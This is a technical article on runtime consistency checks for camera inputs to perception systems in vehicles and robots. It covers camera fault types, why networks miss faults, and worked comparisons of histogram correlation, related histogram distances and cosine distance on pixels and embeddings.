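# Runtime consistency checks on camera inputs to perception systems: histogram correlation, cosine distance and temporal comparison

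## What goes wrong with camera images, and where an input check sits

An input-consistency monitor is software that compares a camera image with another image that should resemble it, and raises an alarm when the two differ too much or, for a camera that has frozen, too little. It is a runtime monitor, which means it checks a system while the system operates. Here that is a perception system, the part of a car, robot, drone or train that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Deep neural networks now do much of that work. The monitor's comparisons are mostly simple. Some correlate two brightness histograms, some measure the cosine distance between two vectors, and some test whether successive frames change in physically possible ways.

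Engineers add input checks because a network usually produces an output whatever the camera delivers. A detector may return an empty list of objects for a black image, just as it does for an empty road. Few published studies test these exact comparisons on redundant cameras, so much of the evidence comes from related fields, such as tamper detection for surveillance cameras.

### From lens to network

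*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) splits a vehicle camera into five components: lens, body, Bayer filter, image sensor and image signal processor (ISP). It lists how each component could fail and how each failure would affect the image.

Dust, raindrops or ice on the outside of the lens hide part of the scene. Dirt can also settle inside the lens, and removing it may require a specialist. An out-of-focus lens blurs the whole image. A stuck shutter or iris causes incorrect exposure, which can make the image anything from slightly dim to entirely black or entirely white.

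The image sensor sits behind the lens and is a grid of tiny receivers that measure light but not colour. To capture colour, a Bayer filter covers the grid with a repeating pattern of two green filters, one red and one blue. Each receiver turns light into electric charge, and a converter turns the charge into a number. A receiver that stops responding leaves a dead pixel, which appears as a dot in the same place in every frame.

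The ISP turns these raw numbers into a picture. It estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from the pixels around it (a step called demosaicing), reduces noise, sharpens, corrects lens distortion and compresses the result. When demosaicing fails, the picture comes out coarse, and greenish because half the filters are green.

The image then travels to the computer that runs the network, and faults can occur on the way. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) includes these in a taxonomy of faults in cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging). Lost packets can remove the lower half of a frame. Frames can also arrive out of order or late. The software that accompanies the taxonomy delays them by up to eight frames, which is 0.8 seconds at ten frames per second. A frozen frame is an old image that arrives repeatedly, as if it were new.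 The software simulates this by repeating the last healthy frame and calls it "silent failure".

Some faults on the link can be detected without analysing the images. *SUNSET* (2026), a testbed for robots that adapt their own software to faults, detects a disconnected camera or a driver problem just by monitoring how often messages arrive. This check would miss a frozen stream whose messages still arrive at the normal rate.

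Possenti and colleagues sort faults by root cause into five categories. Their software has 94 injection routines, which imitate fault symptoms in recorded data, and 41 of these are for cameras.

| Root cause | Camera routines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 15 | Dead pixels, a stuck shutter or iris |
| Environmental | 13 | Dirt on the lens, fog, glare |
| Calibration | 4 | Autofocus error, wrong white balance |
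| Software | 6 | Lost packets, a frozen frame |
| Combined ("synergistic") | 3 | A cracked lens that lets in condensation |

The same image defect can have different causes. Blur can come from a broken image stabiliser (hardware), condensation (environmental) or an autofocus error (calibration), and a monitor that only compares images has no obvious way to distinguish them. The distinction matters more to safety engineers, who work with two standards. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems that malfunction, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but not well enough, such as a working camera in fog. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" loosely for both cases, which suits an input monitor because it receives the same grey image either way.

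Neither catalogue establishes how often each fault happens. Ceccarelli and Secci lacked the reference data to assign credible risk ratings to the faults they list. Possenti and colleagues did not calibrate their severity levels against real degraded hardware, so a monitor that catches every "severe" synthetic crack may still miss a real one. They advise treating results from the software only as evidence of sensitivity.

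### Why the network does not raise the alarm

A neural network applies the same arithmetic to any input array of the right size, whatever values it contains, and outputs an array of the expected size. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) describes how this affects detectors that combine a camera with lidar. Both sensors can stay connected, synchronised and calibrated while they deliver degraded data. The network's first stages still output features of the expected shape, and the corruption passes through the rest of the detector.

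One might hope that the network's confidence would drop. In a classifier, the confidence usually comes from the softmax function, which converts the raw scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for $n$ classes into

$$\sigma(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{x_j}}.$$

Softmax outputs are positive and add up to 1 for every input, including inputs that belong to none of the classes. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then tested them on 10,000 pictures of clothing. About 4,000 of the pictures received a digit label with a softmax value between 0.95 and 1. The rest scored lower, so confidence does carry some information. Dividing the raw scores by 3 before the softmax and rejecting any picture whose top softmax value fell below 0.6 filtered out a large part of the clothing.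 But clothes among digits are an easy case. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, warn against reading raw softmax values as probabilities at all, because the function only normalises the scores.

Object detectors have a further problem, because their most dangerous error is to miss an object, which leaves no output to assign a confidence to. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) points out that a second sensor can verify an object that the detector reports, but a missed object goes unnoticed. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) raise the same problem with detectors that miss pedestrians or workers without warning.

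Frozen frames are particularly hard to notice from the output, at least at first. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, froze the wrist camera of simulated robot arms controlled by two vision-language-action models, networks that turn images and instructions into movements. They compared the direction of the commands with those the models gave on clean images, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For the first 20 steps the median similarity was 0.99 to 1.00, so an observer who saw only those commands would have had almost no sign of the fault. By steps 50 to 79 it had fallen to between −0.10 and 0.07, but the models kept issuing commands throughout. These models are robot policies, not detectors, and nobody had designed them to report a fault.

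### Where a monitor can sit, and what it can test

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) sorts monitors by whether they check the network's input, its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) or its output. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) use the same division in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* and identify a weakness in each type. Input monitors catch obvious anomalies but are less effective on subtle ones. Activation monitors give more insight into why errors occur, but they often need a lot of computing power. Output monitors are simple, but they are subject to the overconfidence described above.

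Input monitors work with any network and can raise an alarm before the network finishes its computation. Ferreira and colleagues observe that, because an input monitor is independent of the network, it has no information about which images that network can handle. It may reject a hazy image that the detector would have processed correctly.

Designers can put three different questions to an image, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

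An operating-domain monitor checks whether a system is within its intended operating conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a network that finds runways in pictures from a landing aircraft. The monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against a permitted approach cone. It doesn't check the pixels, so it accepts a ruined image if the aircraft is correctly placed.

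Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an image resembles the training data. Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges in every training image, then fitted a statistical distribution to each property. Their monitor flags any new image with a value in the extreme tails. On images with the heaviest random noise, the runway detector erred 82% of the time. The monitor flagged all of those images, while one based on the network's own raw scores flagged about 13%.

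Adding up the published rates shows a weakness in the four statistics. They flagged about 19% of the ordinary test images, and the detector had handled most of those flagged images correctly. They also flagged about 19% of images with a medium level of "frosted" blur, so that level of blur made them no more likely to flag an image.

A consistency check tests whether an image agrees with a related one, such as the previous frame or the view from a neighbouring camera. It can detect a frozen frame that other checks miss. The frame may be sharp, well exposed and similar to the training data, and the vehicle may be where it should be, but the frame matches the previous one too closely or differs from what a neighbouring camera shows. However, if an animal that was not in the network's training data walks onto the road in clear light, the images from two working cameras will agree, and a consistency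 check will pass both.

Cheng and colleagues note that nobody can supply the ground truth about which objects are present while a system runs, so monitors have to detect errors indirectly. The methods they list include redundancy and consistency over time. Most published work applies these ideas to the network's predictions. For instance, Ferreira and colleagues cite a monitor that runs an object detector on images from two cameras and treats disagreement as a sign of a missed object. An input-consistency monitor applies the same ideas one step earlier, to the images.

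### Recall, false alarms and the threshold

Each comparison produces a score, which the monitor checks against a threshold. It normally raises an alarm when a similarity score falls below the threshold or a distance score rises above it. Recall and the false-positive rate describe how well this works. Recall is the share of real faults that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy frames that it flags.

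For a sense of scale, take the rates in *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026). The monitor there is a trained fault detector and not an image comparison, but the bookkeeping is the same. It recognised 86.0% of camera failures and 99.9% of clean samples. Suppose it kept those rates over 10,000 frames of which 100 were faulty:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
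|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty frames | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Healthy frames | 10 | 9,890 | 9,900 |

Recall is 86/100, or 0.86, and the false-positive rate is 10/9,900, or about 0.001. About nine alarms in ten are real, but that proportion depends on how common faults are. With one faulty frame in 10,000, the same detector would raise about a dozen false alarms for every true one. In the published test, more than 99% of fault alarms were correct, but judging by the reported rates, roughly a third of the samples were faulty, far more than any working camera should produce.

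Even a low false-positive rate produces many false flags at camera frame rates. At ten frames per second, a camera produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-positive rate of 0.001 means 36 false flags an hour. This is one reason practical systems wait for several bad frames before they act. Ferreira and colleagues list, among the standard metrics, recall at the threshold where the monitor accepts 95% of valid inputs. That threshold is reasonable for ranking methods in a paper, but on a ten-frame-per-second camera it would produce a false flag every two seconds on average, which is far too often for a vehicle.

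A stricter threshold catches fainter dirt but also flags more shadows. Published recall figures should also be compared with care, because authors count different things as a hit. Some count camera faults, while others count only images on which the network went wrong. By the second standard, the four image statistics of Dario and colleagues caught only about a fifth of the runway detector's errors on ordinary test images.

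### Choosing the reference

The image or stored statistics on the other side of the comparison are the reference, and there are three places to get one.

Another camera with an overlapping view captures the same scene at the same moment, so dirt on one lens or a freeze in one stream shows up as disagreement between the two images. Even when both cameras work properly, their images differ somewhat because their views are never identical. The check can also miss a common-cause failure, in which one event degrades several cameras at once. Fog, for example, can leave two poor images that agree closely.

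Comparing a frame with earlier ones from the same camera needs no extra hardware, and the viewpoint is almost the same. But the scene changes between frames, especially when the camera moves (ego-motion), and slow faults are hard to detect. Mud that builds up over an hour, for example, changes each frame very little from the one before.

Stored statistics, such as an average histogram from a period when the camera was known to be healthy, can expose that kind of slow drift. They also go out of date, because a histogram from noon is a poor guide to dusk. Updating them with every frame keeps them current, but mud that builds up slowly will eventually become part of the reference. The usual precaution is to keep a clean reference, which the monitor updates only with frames it has already accepted as healthy. Dirt can still enter this reference if each day's addition is faint enough to pass the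 threshold.

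## Histogram correlation: comparing the distribution of brightness and colour

A histogram counts how many of an image's pixels fall into each range, or bin, of brightness or colour. Histogram correlation measures how closely the current frame's bin counts follow those of the reference. It is quick, needs no training, and works with any kind of reference.

Matching images by their histograms began in object recognition. In *Color Indexing*, Swain and Ballard (1991) wanted robots to recognise familiar things, such as cereal boxes and shirts, by colour alone. They stored a colour histogram for each of 66 objects and matched 32 new pictures against them. The right object ranked first for 29 pictures and second for the other three. Histograms suited the task because they stay the same when an object moves sideways or turns within the picture, and change only slowly when something hides part of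 it. When Swain and Ballard cut away the bottom third and the right-hand third of every picture, the right object still ranked among the top three.

Video researchers adopted similar comparisons in the 1990s to find cuts between shots, since a histogram changes little when people move about but sharply when the scene changes. Transitions that gradually blend one shot into the next were harder to detect, and Zhang, Kankanhalli and Smoliar needed a separate "twin-comparison" method for them in *Automatic partitioning of full-motion video*. Dirt that builds up on a lens is similarly hard to detect because it also changes the image gradually.

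A camera monitor has a different purpose from either of these. It should detect when part of the image is hidden, so the tolerance that made histograms attractive in 1991 is partly a drawback here.

### Computing the score

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose a colour space and divide it into $n$ bins.
2. Count the pixels in each bin.
3. Normalise, by dividing each count by the total number of pixels.
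4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the two sets of bin values.
5. Raise an alarm if the correlation is below a threshold.

For histograms $H$ and $K$, OpenCV's *Histogram Comparison*, a guide to the widely used open-source vision library, defines the correlation as

$$r(H,K)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i-\bar H)(K_i-\bar K)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i-\bar H)^2\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}(K_i-\bar K)^2}},$$

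where $\bar H$ and $\bar K$ are the mean values per bin. The result is 1 when the two histograms have the same shape. It is negative when one tends to be full where the other is empty. If either histogram is perfectly flat, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined, so the software needs a rule for that case. Step 3 makes no difference to $r$, because multiplying every count by the same number leaves a correlation unchanged, but most of the alternative measures below depend on it.

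The simplest colour space is greyscale. Another common choice is HSV, which separates hue and saturation from value (brightness). Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, built a detector for fake images on a car's camera link. Its histogram has 50 bins for hue and 60 for saturation, 3,000 combinations in all, and leaves out brightness to make the check less sensitive to lighting.

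Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000) explain in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval* that histograms with very wide bins cannot distinguish different images, while very narrow bins separate nearly identical colours so that they never match. However, Swain and Ballard's results hardly changed between 64 usable bins and more than 8,000, which they attribute to shading and camera noise spreading each colour over several bins. Marín-Reyes, Lorenzo-Navarro and Castrillón-Santana (2016), who matched pictures of people from surveillance cameras in *Comparative study of histogram distance measures for re-identification*, recommend starting with 16 or 32 bins.

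Counting pixels into bins takes almost all of the computation. A frame of 1280 × 720 pixels requires 921,600 additions to the bins, whereas correlating two 32-bin histograms takes a few hundred operations. Swain and Ballard took about 40 milliseconds to build a histogram on a special-purpose board and 2 milliseconds to compare two 2,048-bin histograms on a workstation. Both steps are trivial on current hardware. In *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) ran a camera-tamper detector on an ordinary processor at about 1,270 frames per second at 1280 × 720. Their detector samples pixels for brightness and texture instead of building a full histogram, but they treat its computational load as an upper limit for the simpler methods they tested, including a histogram check.

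### A worked example

In this example, a greyscale image has 100 pixels and its histogram has four bins, from dark to bright. The reference histogram is (10, 40, 30, 20). Its mean is 25, so the deviations are (−15, 15, 5, −5), and their squares add up to 500.

Suppose the exposure rises by one bin, as it might when a vehicle leaves a shaded street. Each group of pixels moves up a bin, except the brightest 20, which are already at the top. The new histogram is (0, 10, 40, 50), with deviations (−25, −15, 15, 25) and a sum of squares of 1,700. The correlation is

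$$r=\frac{375-225+75-125}{\sqrt{500\times1700}}=\frac{100}{922}\approx0.11.$$

Now suppose instead that something black covers 20% of the image, and that the hidden pixels were an even sample of the whole. Every bin loses a fifth of its pixels and the darkest bin gains 20, which gives (28, 32, 24, 16). The deviations are (3, 7, −1, −9), with a sum of squares of 140, and

$$r=\frac{-45+105-5+45}{\sqrt{500\times140}}=\frac{100}{265}\approx0.38.$$

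The harmless exposure change scores lower than the cover, which is a fault, so no single threshold flags only the cover. A threshold of 0.5 flags both, 0.2 flags only the exposure change, and 0.1 flags neither. If a software fault mirrors an image or shuffles its pixels at random, the histogram stays the same and the image scores exactly 1 against the original.

OpenCV's demonstration with photographs shows the same pattern as the crude four-bin example. The histogram of half an image had a correlation of 0.93 with the histogram of the whole image. The histograms of two test images taken in very different light had correlations of 0.18 and 0.12 with that of the whole image.

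### Where the wrong ranking comes from

The most basic cause is that a histogram does not record where pixels are. A black patch changes the histogram only by moving the pixels it covers into the darkest bin, so a small patch changes it only slightly. With the reference above, a black patch over 5% of the image gives (14.5, 38, 28.5, 19) and a correlation of 0.99, even if the patch is where pedestrians usually appear.

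Ingibergsson, Schultz and Kraft (2016), in *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures*, tested two histogram rules on a farming robot's stereo camera. The rules required at least 10% of the brightness bins to contain a pixel and the fullest bin to exceed the emptiest by more than 1,000 pixels. These rules, which use no reference image, caught a covered lens but missed partial covers. Peri and Wool's histogram detector did no better than guessing when they pasted only a small picture of a stop sign or red light into frames from BDD100k, a large and varied set of driving videos.

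The formula also treats neighbouring bins as unrelated. A pixel that brightens slightly and crosses a bin boundary counts as a mismatch, just as if it had gone from black to white. The exposure rise scores so badly because four-fifths of the pixels changed bins, though none moved further than the next one. Swain and Ballard tested this effect on a different bin-by-bin measure by multiplying all pixel values by a constant. Matching remained useful while the brightness was within about 15% of its true value. At 0.4 times the original brightness, the right object ranked above only 62% of the others on average, compared with 50% by chance.

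Large peaks cause the opposite problem, because they can hide a total failure. The correlation multiplies and squares deviations, so the fullest bins largely determine the result. Suppose a night scene has the histogram (90, 6, 3, 1) and the lens is then completely blocked, which changes the histogram to (100, 0, 0, 0). The correlation between the two is 0.999, even though the ten pixels that contained headlights, road markings and everything else of interest have gone dark.

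### Other ways to compare two histograms

Several other measures deal with some of these weaknesses. In the table, $h_i$ and $k_i$ are the normalised bin values, and $\hat h_i$ and $\hat k_i$ are their running totals from the darkest bin up to bin $i$. The last three columns give the result of each formula for the examples above.

| Measure | Formula | Exposure rise | 20% cover | Blocked at night |
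|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (1 = same) | as above | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.999 |
| Intersection (1 = same) | $\sum_i\min(h_i,k_i)$ | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Chi-square (0 = same) | $\tfrac12\sum_i\frac{(h_i-k_i)^2}{h_i+k_i}$ | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Bhattacharyya (0 = same) | $\sqrt{1-\sum_i\sqrt{h_ik_i}}$ | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Earth mover's (0 = same) | $\sum_i\lvert\hat h_i-\hat k_i\rvert$ | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

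All of these formulas rank the harmless exposure rise as the biggest change. Cosine similarity does too, with 0.73 for the exposure rise and 0.92 for the cover. Changing the formula does not fix the check by itself, though each formula has its uses.

Intersection, which Swain and Ballard introduced, is the easiest to interpret. A value of 0.82 means that 82% of the pixels have a counterpart in the same bin of the other histogram. Intersection doesn't square any values, so a tall peak counts only in proportion to its pixels, and the score for the blocked camera at night drops to 0.90. This interpretation requires each histogram to add up to 1. OpenCV's demonstration scales histograms differently, so an image compared with itself has an intersection of 24.39.

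Chi-square divides each squared difference by the amount in the bin, which gives sparsely filled bins more influence. Implementations differ in which amount they divide by. OpenCV's standard version uses only the first histogram, so the result depends on which image comes first. Bins that are empty in that image need special treatment.

The Bhattacharyya distance, sometimes called the Hellinger distance, takes square roots instead. This also reduces the influence of large peaks and avoids dividing by the contents of individual bins. It is the only measure in the table that rates the blocked camera at night as worse than the partial cover by day.

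Of these measures, only earth mover's distance accounts for how close bins are to each other. It treats a histogram as piles of earth and computes the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. The table gives the formula for one dimension, such as brightness, with distance measured in bins. An exposure change that moves every pixel by $s$ grey levels gives an earth mover's distance of $s$ levels. A black cover over a fraction $f$ of an image with mean brightness $m$ gives a distance of $fm$, if it hides a representative sample of the pixels. On a scale from 0 to 255, a 20% cover on an image with a mean of 110 therefore gives a distance of 22 levels. An exposure change of less than 22 levels gives a smaller distance than the cover, as it should. The worked example ranks the two the wrong way round because each of its four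 bins is 64 levels wide, which makes its exposure change a large one.

In one dimension, the earth mover's distance is as fast to calculate as the bin-by-bin measures. For colour histograms with two or three dimensions, it can be much slower. Marín-Reyes and colleagues state that its computation time grows with $n^3\log n$, compared with $n$ for those measures. *EMD-L1* describes a faster algorithm and gives lighting variation as one reason bin-by-bin comparisons fail.

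The theoretical advantage does not always produce better results. Marín-Reyes and colleagues tested seven measures, including correlation and earth mover's distance, and got the best results from Bhattacharyya, chi-square and intersection. In *A Hybrid Framework for Statistical Feature Selection and Image-Based Noise-Defect Detection* (2024), Bhattacharyya was the most reliable of four measures, including correlation, at telling real defects from noise. The better measures can differ very little. *Towards an Accurate and Effective Robot Vision* (2025) reports F-measures (which combine precision and recall) of 0.810 for Bhattacharyya and 0.807 for chi-square on HSV histograms, for a robot that recognises rooms.

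These studies give reason to doubt that correlation is the best default, but none of them involved a faulty camera, so they can't settle which measure a monitor should use. The Bhattacharyya measure is also sensitive to lighting changes. A check based on it raised an alarm on every simulated lighting step that Ma and colleagues tried.

### Histograms for each region

Checks usually recover some information about position by dividing the image into a grid and comparing each cell's histogram with that of the same cell in the reference. Suppose the 5% patch that left the whole-image correlation at 0.99 fills one cell of a 20-cell grid, and that the cell previously had the same mix of brightness as the whole image. The cell's histogram changes from (10%, 40%, 30%, 20%) to (100%, 0%, 0%, 0%), and its correlation drops to −0.77. A mirrored image will usually fail as well, unless the scene is symmetrical.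 Shuffling pixels within a cell still has no effect on the result.

Boreczky and Rowe (1996), in *Comparison of video shot boundary detection techniques*, also found that regional histograms did best among the methods they compared for finding cuts between video shots. Marín-Reyes and colleagues found that dividing each picture of a person into 5 or 10 horizontal stripes clearly improved matching, but 25 made it worse, because each stripe then had so few pixels that many bins were empty. Their pictures were often just 48 pixels wide. Images from a vehicle camera have more pixels, so they can be divided into many more regions before this becomes a problem.

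Dividing the image into cells hardly increases processing time, since the monitor still counts each pixel once, but it causes more false alarms. A passing lorry that barely changes the whole-image histogram can fill a single cell. Checking more cells also creates more chances for error. If each of 20 cells has a false-positive rate of 0.001 and the errors are independent, about 2% of healthy frames will have at least one flagged cell. At ten frames per second, that is around 700 frames an hour, compared with 36 for a single histogram with the same false-positive rate. Requiring several flagged cells before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but makes the monitor somewhat less sensitive to small patches.

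*Object Recognition with Color Cooccurrence Histograms* counts pairs of coloured pixels that occur together, instead of single pixels. This would detect a random shuffle of the pixels, because shuffling breaks up the pairs. However, the histogram is larger, because every combination of two colours needs its own bin.

### Correcting for exposure

Comparing histograms by region does not correct for changes in lighting, but removing brightness before counting pixels can reduce this problem. Swain and Ballard divided each pixel's red, green and blue values by their sum, which leaves the proportions unchanged when the light only gets stronger or weaker. This made matching independent of light intensity but slightly less accurate. On average, the right object outranked 98.0% of the others, down from 99.9% with full colour under constant light. *Color Constant Color Indexing* instead uses ratios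 between neighbouring pixels, which also helps when the light varies in colour or across the scene.

A monitor that ignores brightness can miss faults that mainly affect brightness. For example, an iris stuck half closed produces a dim image with roughly the right colour proportions, so the monitor will pass it. Colour proportions are also undefined for black pixels, because their channel values sum to zero.

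A histogram that leaves out brightness can still detect large changes. Peri and Wool used the Bhattacharyya distance to compare hue and saturation histograms of successive frames from their test car. When they replaced a whole frame with a picture of a stop sign, any threshold from 0.35 to 0.45 separated the fakes from the real frames with no errors in 10,000 pairs. A picture of a red light was harder to detect, and they could miss fewer than 1% of the fakes only by accepting false alarms on more than 5% of real pairs. All the driving took place by day, in spring, around one university.

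Histogram equalisation replaces each pixel's brightness with its rank in the image, stretched over the full range. If the exposure rises without saturating any pixels, the ranks stay the same. Xu, Min and Cheung (2018) use this in *A Robust Background Initialization Algorithm with Superpixel Motion Detection* to recognise lighting changes in surveillance video. They compute the Bhattacharyya distance twice, once on the raw brightness histograms and once on the equalised ones. A large raw distance with a small equalised distance indicates that the lighting has changed but the scene has not. A monitor could use the same test to suppress alarms caused by lighting changes.

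Equalisation pushes every histogram towards the same flat shape, so it removes real differences between images along with those caused by lighting. A uniformly black cover is still detectable, because pixels with equal values stay equal and form one tall bin. A cover with some texture or noise spreads over many bins and may go undetected. Correlation works particularly poorly after equalisation, because when two histograms are nearly flat it compares little more than the small bumps that remain.

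Exposure compensation tries to undo the change in brightness. In the worked example, shifting the brightened histogram back by one bin gives (10, 40, 50, 0), and its correlation with the reference rises from 0.11 to 0.76. But if the monitor finds the shift by trying several and keeping the best score, the covered image's score also rises, from 0.38 to 0.56. The harmless brightened image now scores higher than the covered one, but the gap is fairly narrow. If the camera reports its exposure time and gain, the monitor can calculate the correction from those settings, and the covered image's score stays at 0.38. Neither method can bring the harmless image's score back to 1, because two groups of pixels merged in the brightest bin and can't be separated using the image alone.

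## Cosine distance: comparing pixel vectors and neural embeddings

Cosine distance treats two images as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and measures the angle between them. The numbers can be histogram counts, pixel values or an embedding, which is a neural network's summary of an image as a vector. The formula is the same for all three, but the faults it can detect depend on which one is used.

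For two vectors $x$ and $y$ of equal length, the cosine similarity and cosine distance are

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}},\qquad d(x,y)=1-\cos(x,y).$$

The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Pixel values and bin counts are never negative, so the similarity between vectors of them cannot fall below 0. Embeddings can contain negative numbers, so their similarity can be as low as −1, which is a cosine distance of 2.

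To compare pixels, the software joins the rows of each image into one long vector. The formula then multiplies each pixel by the one at the same position in the other image. Mirroring a picture therefore changes its score, even though its histogram stays the same.

### A four-pixel example

The table compares a four-pixel image, (100, 120, 140, 160), with several altered versions. The last column gives the Pearson correlation of the pixels, which is the cosine similarity after subtracting each image's mean.

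| Second image | Pixels | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bright | (50, 60, 70, 80) | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 50 added | (150, 170, 190, 210) | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| 90 subtracted | (10, 30, 50, 70) | 0.943 | 1.00 |
| A tenth of the contrast | (127, 129, 131, 133) | 0.988 | 1.00 |
| Uniform grey | (130, 130, 130, 130) | 0.986 | undefined |
| Mirrored | (160, 140, 120, 100) | 0.943 | −1.00 |
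| Last pixel covered | (100, 120, 140, 0) | 0.795 | −0.58 |

Halving the brightness does not change the cosine distance, because multiplying a vector by a positive constant (a uniform gain) changes its length but not its direction. Adding or subtracting a constant (an offset) does change the direction, though sometimes only slightly.

The uniform grey frame has lost the whole picture, yet its cosine similarity is 0.986, or an angle of about 10 degrees. A threshold of 0.95 would pass this frame but flag the image with 90 subtracted, which still has all its detail.

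This happens because the average brightness dominates the vector. If an image has mean brightness $m$ and standard deviation $s$, its similarity to any uniform grey frame is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(s/m)^2}}.$$

In the example, $m$ is 130 and $s$ is about 22. A higher-contrast photograph with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 50 would still have a similarity of 0.91 to a blank frame. The blank frame's shade of grey doesn't affect the similarity unless the frame is completely black, in which case the formula divides zero by zero.

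Black covers lower the similarity more. If a cover hides a representative fraction $f$ of the pixels, the similarity is $\sqrt{1-f}$, or about 0.975 for a 5% cover. In the low-contrast example, losing the whole picture would therefore give a higher similarity than covering 5% of it in black.

### Subtracting the mean

Subtracting each image's mean removes the effect of average brightness. The four-pixel image becomes (−30, −10, 10, 30), and the uniform frame becomes (0, 0, 0, 0). Their correlation is then undefined (zero divided by zero), as it is for a flat histogram.

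Without an explicit rule for this case, the result depends on the programming library. Standard floating-point arithmetic returns NaN ("not a number"), and checking whether NaN is below 0.9 gives false, so a monitor that uses this check would raise no alarm for a perfectly blank image. Some libraries instead enforce a tiny minimum denominator and return 0, which would trigger the alarm even for two identical blank frames.

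It is safer to measure the standard deviation first and report a very low value as a separate fault. The limit has to be above zero, because a covered camera still produces some sensor noise, but low enough that the monitor doesn't flag ordinary low-contrast scenes, such as a dark road.

A separate contrast check also helps when an image loses only part of its contrast. Gain and offset don't affect correlation, so the version with a tenth of the contrast scores 1. In a real camera, noise and rounding would lower that score by an unpredictable amount.

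The same relationship explains why cosine similarity and correlation give such different results for histograms. In the earlier exposure example, the histograms were (10, 40, 30, 20) and (0, 10, 40, 50). Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{0+400+1200+1000}{\sqrt{3000\times4200}}=\frac{2600}{3550}\approx0.73,$$

while their correlation is only 0.11. Both histograms have a mean of 25, which contributes $4\times25\times25=2500$ to the numerator. Subtracting the means leaves only 100. The denominator shrinks too, but not by enough to make up for this. Most of the 0.73 reflects the fact that both histograms contain 100 pixels in four bins. A threshold chosen for one measure is therefore useless for the other.

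### From pixels to embeddings

Pixel comparisons work only if the two images line up. Shifting a row of narrow stripes, (100, 160, 100, 160), sideways by one pixel gives (160, 100, 160, 100), which has a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the original and a correlation of −1. Embeddings depend less on exact positions, so in principle they are better suited to images from moving cameras.

The first step is to choose an encoder, the network that turns images into embeddings. OpenAI trained the CLIP encoders on 400 million captioned images, and Meta trained the DINOv2 encoders on 142 million unlabeled images. Encoders usually shrink the image first, which can blend a small defect such as a dead pixel into its surroundings.

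The second step is normalisation, which divides the embedding by its length so that only its direction remains. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, point out that cosine distance and ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance are then equivalent. For vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1,

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2\,(1-\cos(u,v)),$$

so a cosine distance of 0.02 always corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 0.2. The choice between them changes the threshold but not the ranking of images.

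The monitor then computes the distance for the whole image or region by region. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) describes a regional method for measuring how image-generation services alter pictures. DINOv2 produces an embedding for each cell of a 37 × 37 grid, and the method computes the cosine distance between matching cells. A small change barely affects the average over all 1,369 cells, but the 99th percentile depends on the 14 or so cells that changed most. A camera monitor could use the 99th percentile to look for a spot of dirt, although each cell's embedding also contains some information from the rest of the image.

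The last step is to calibrate the threshold. A distance of 0.1 may be normal for one encoder and a sign of a fault for another, so engineers have to measure distances on healthy images, and preferably on faulty ones too, before they set it.

### What encoders learn to ignore

Many encoders learn to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same image, so that a dog can still be recognized in a dim or blurry photograph. This makes dimming and blur harder for a monitor to detect by comparing embeddings. If the training worked perfectly, the sharp and blurred images would have identical embeddings, and no cosine distance threshold could separate them.

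An experiment by Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, indicates the size of this problem. During training, they randomly changed the brightness and contrast of images and blurred half of them. They then tested how well the length of an embedding could reveal a damaged image, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen damaged image gets a more abnormal score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

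Mild blur and halved contrast both scored 0.50. Das and Chaudhari tentatively suggest that training had made the encoder insensitive to them. Much stronger blur and a 90% loss of contrast both scored 0.76. Replacing each 8 × 8 block of pixels with its average, which wasn't part of the training, scored 0.99. The test used only the length of the embedding, which cosine distance ignores. The embedding's direction might have revealed the mild damage, but a monitor that uses only cosine distance cannot use the length, which exposed the blocky images.

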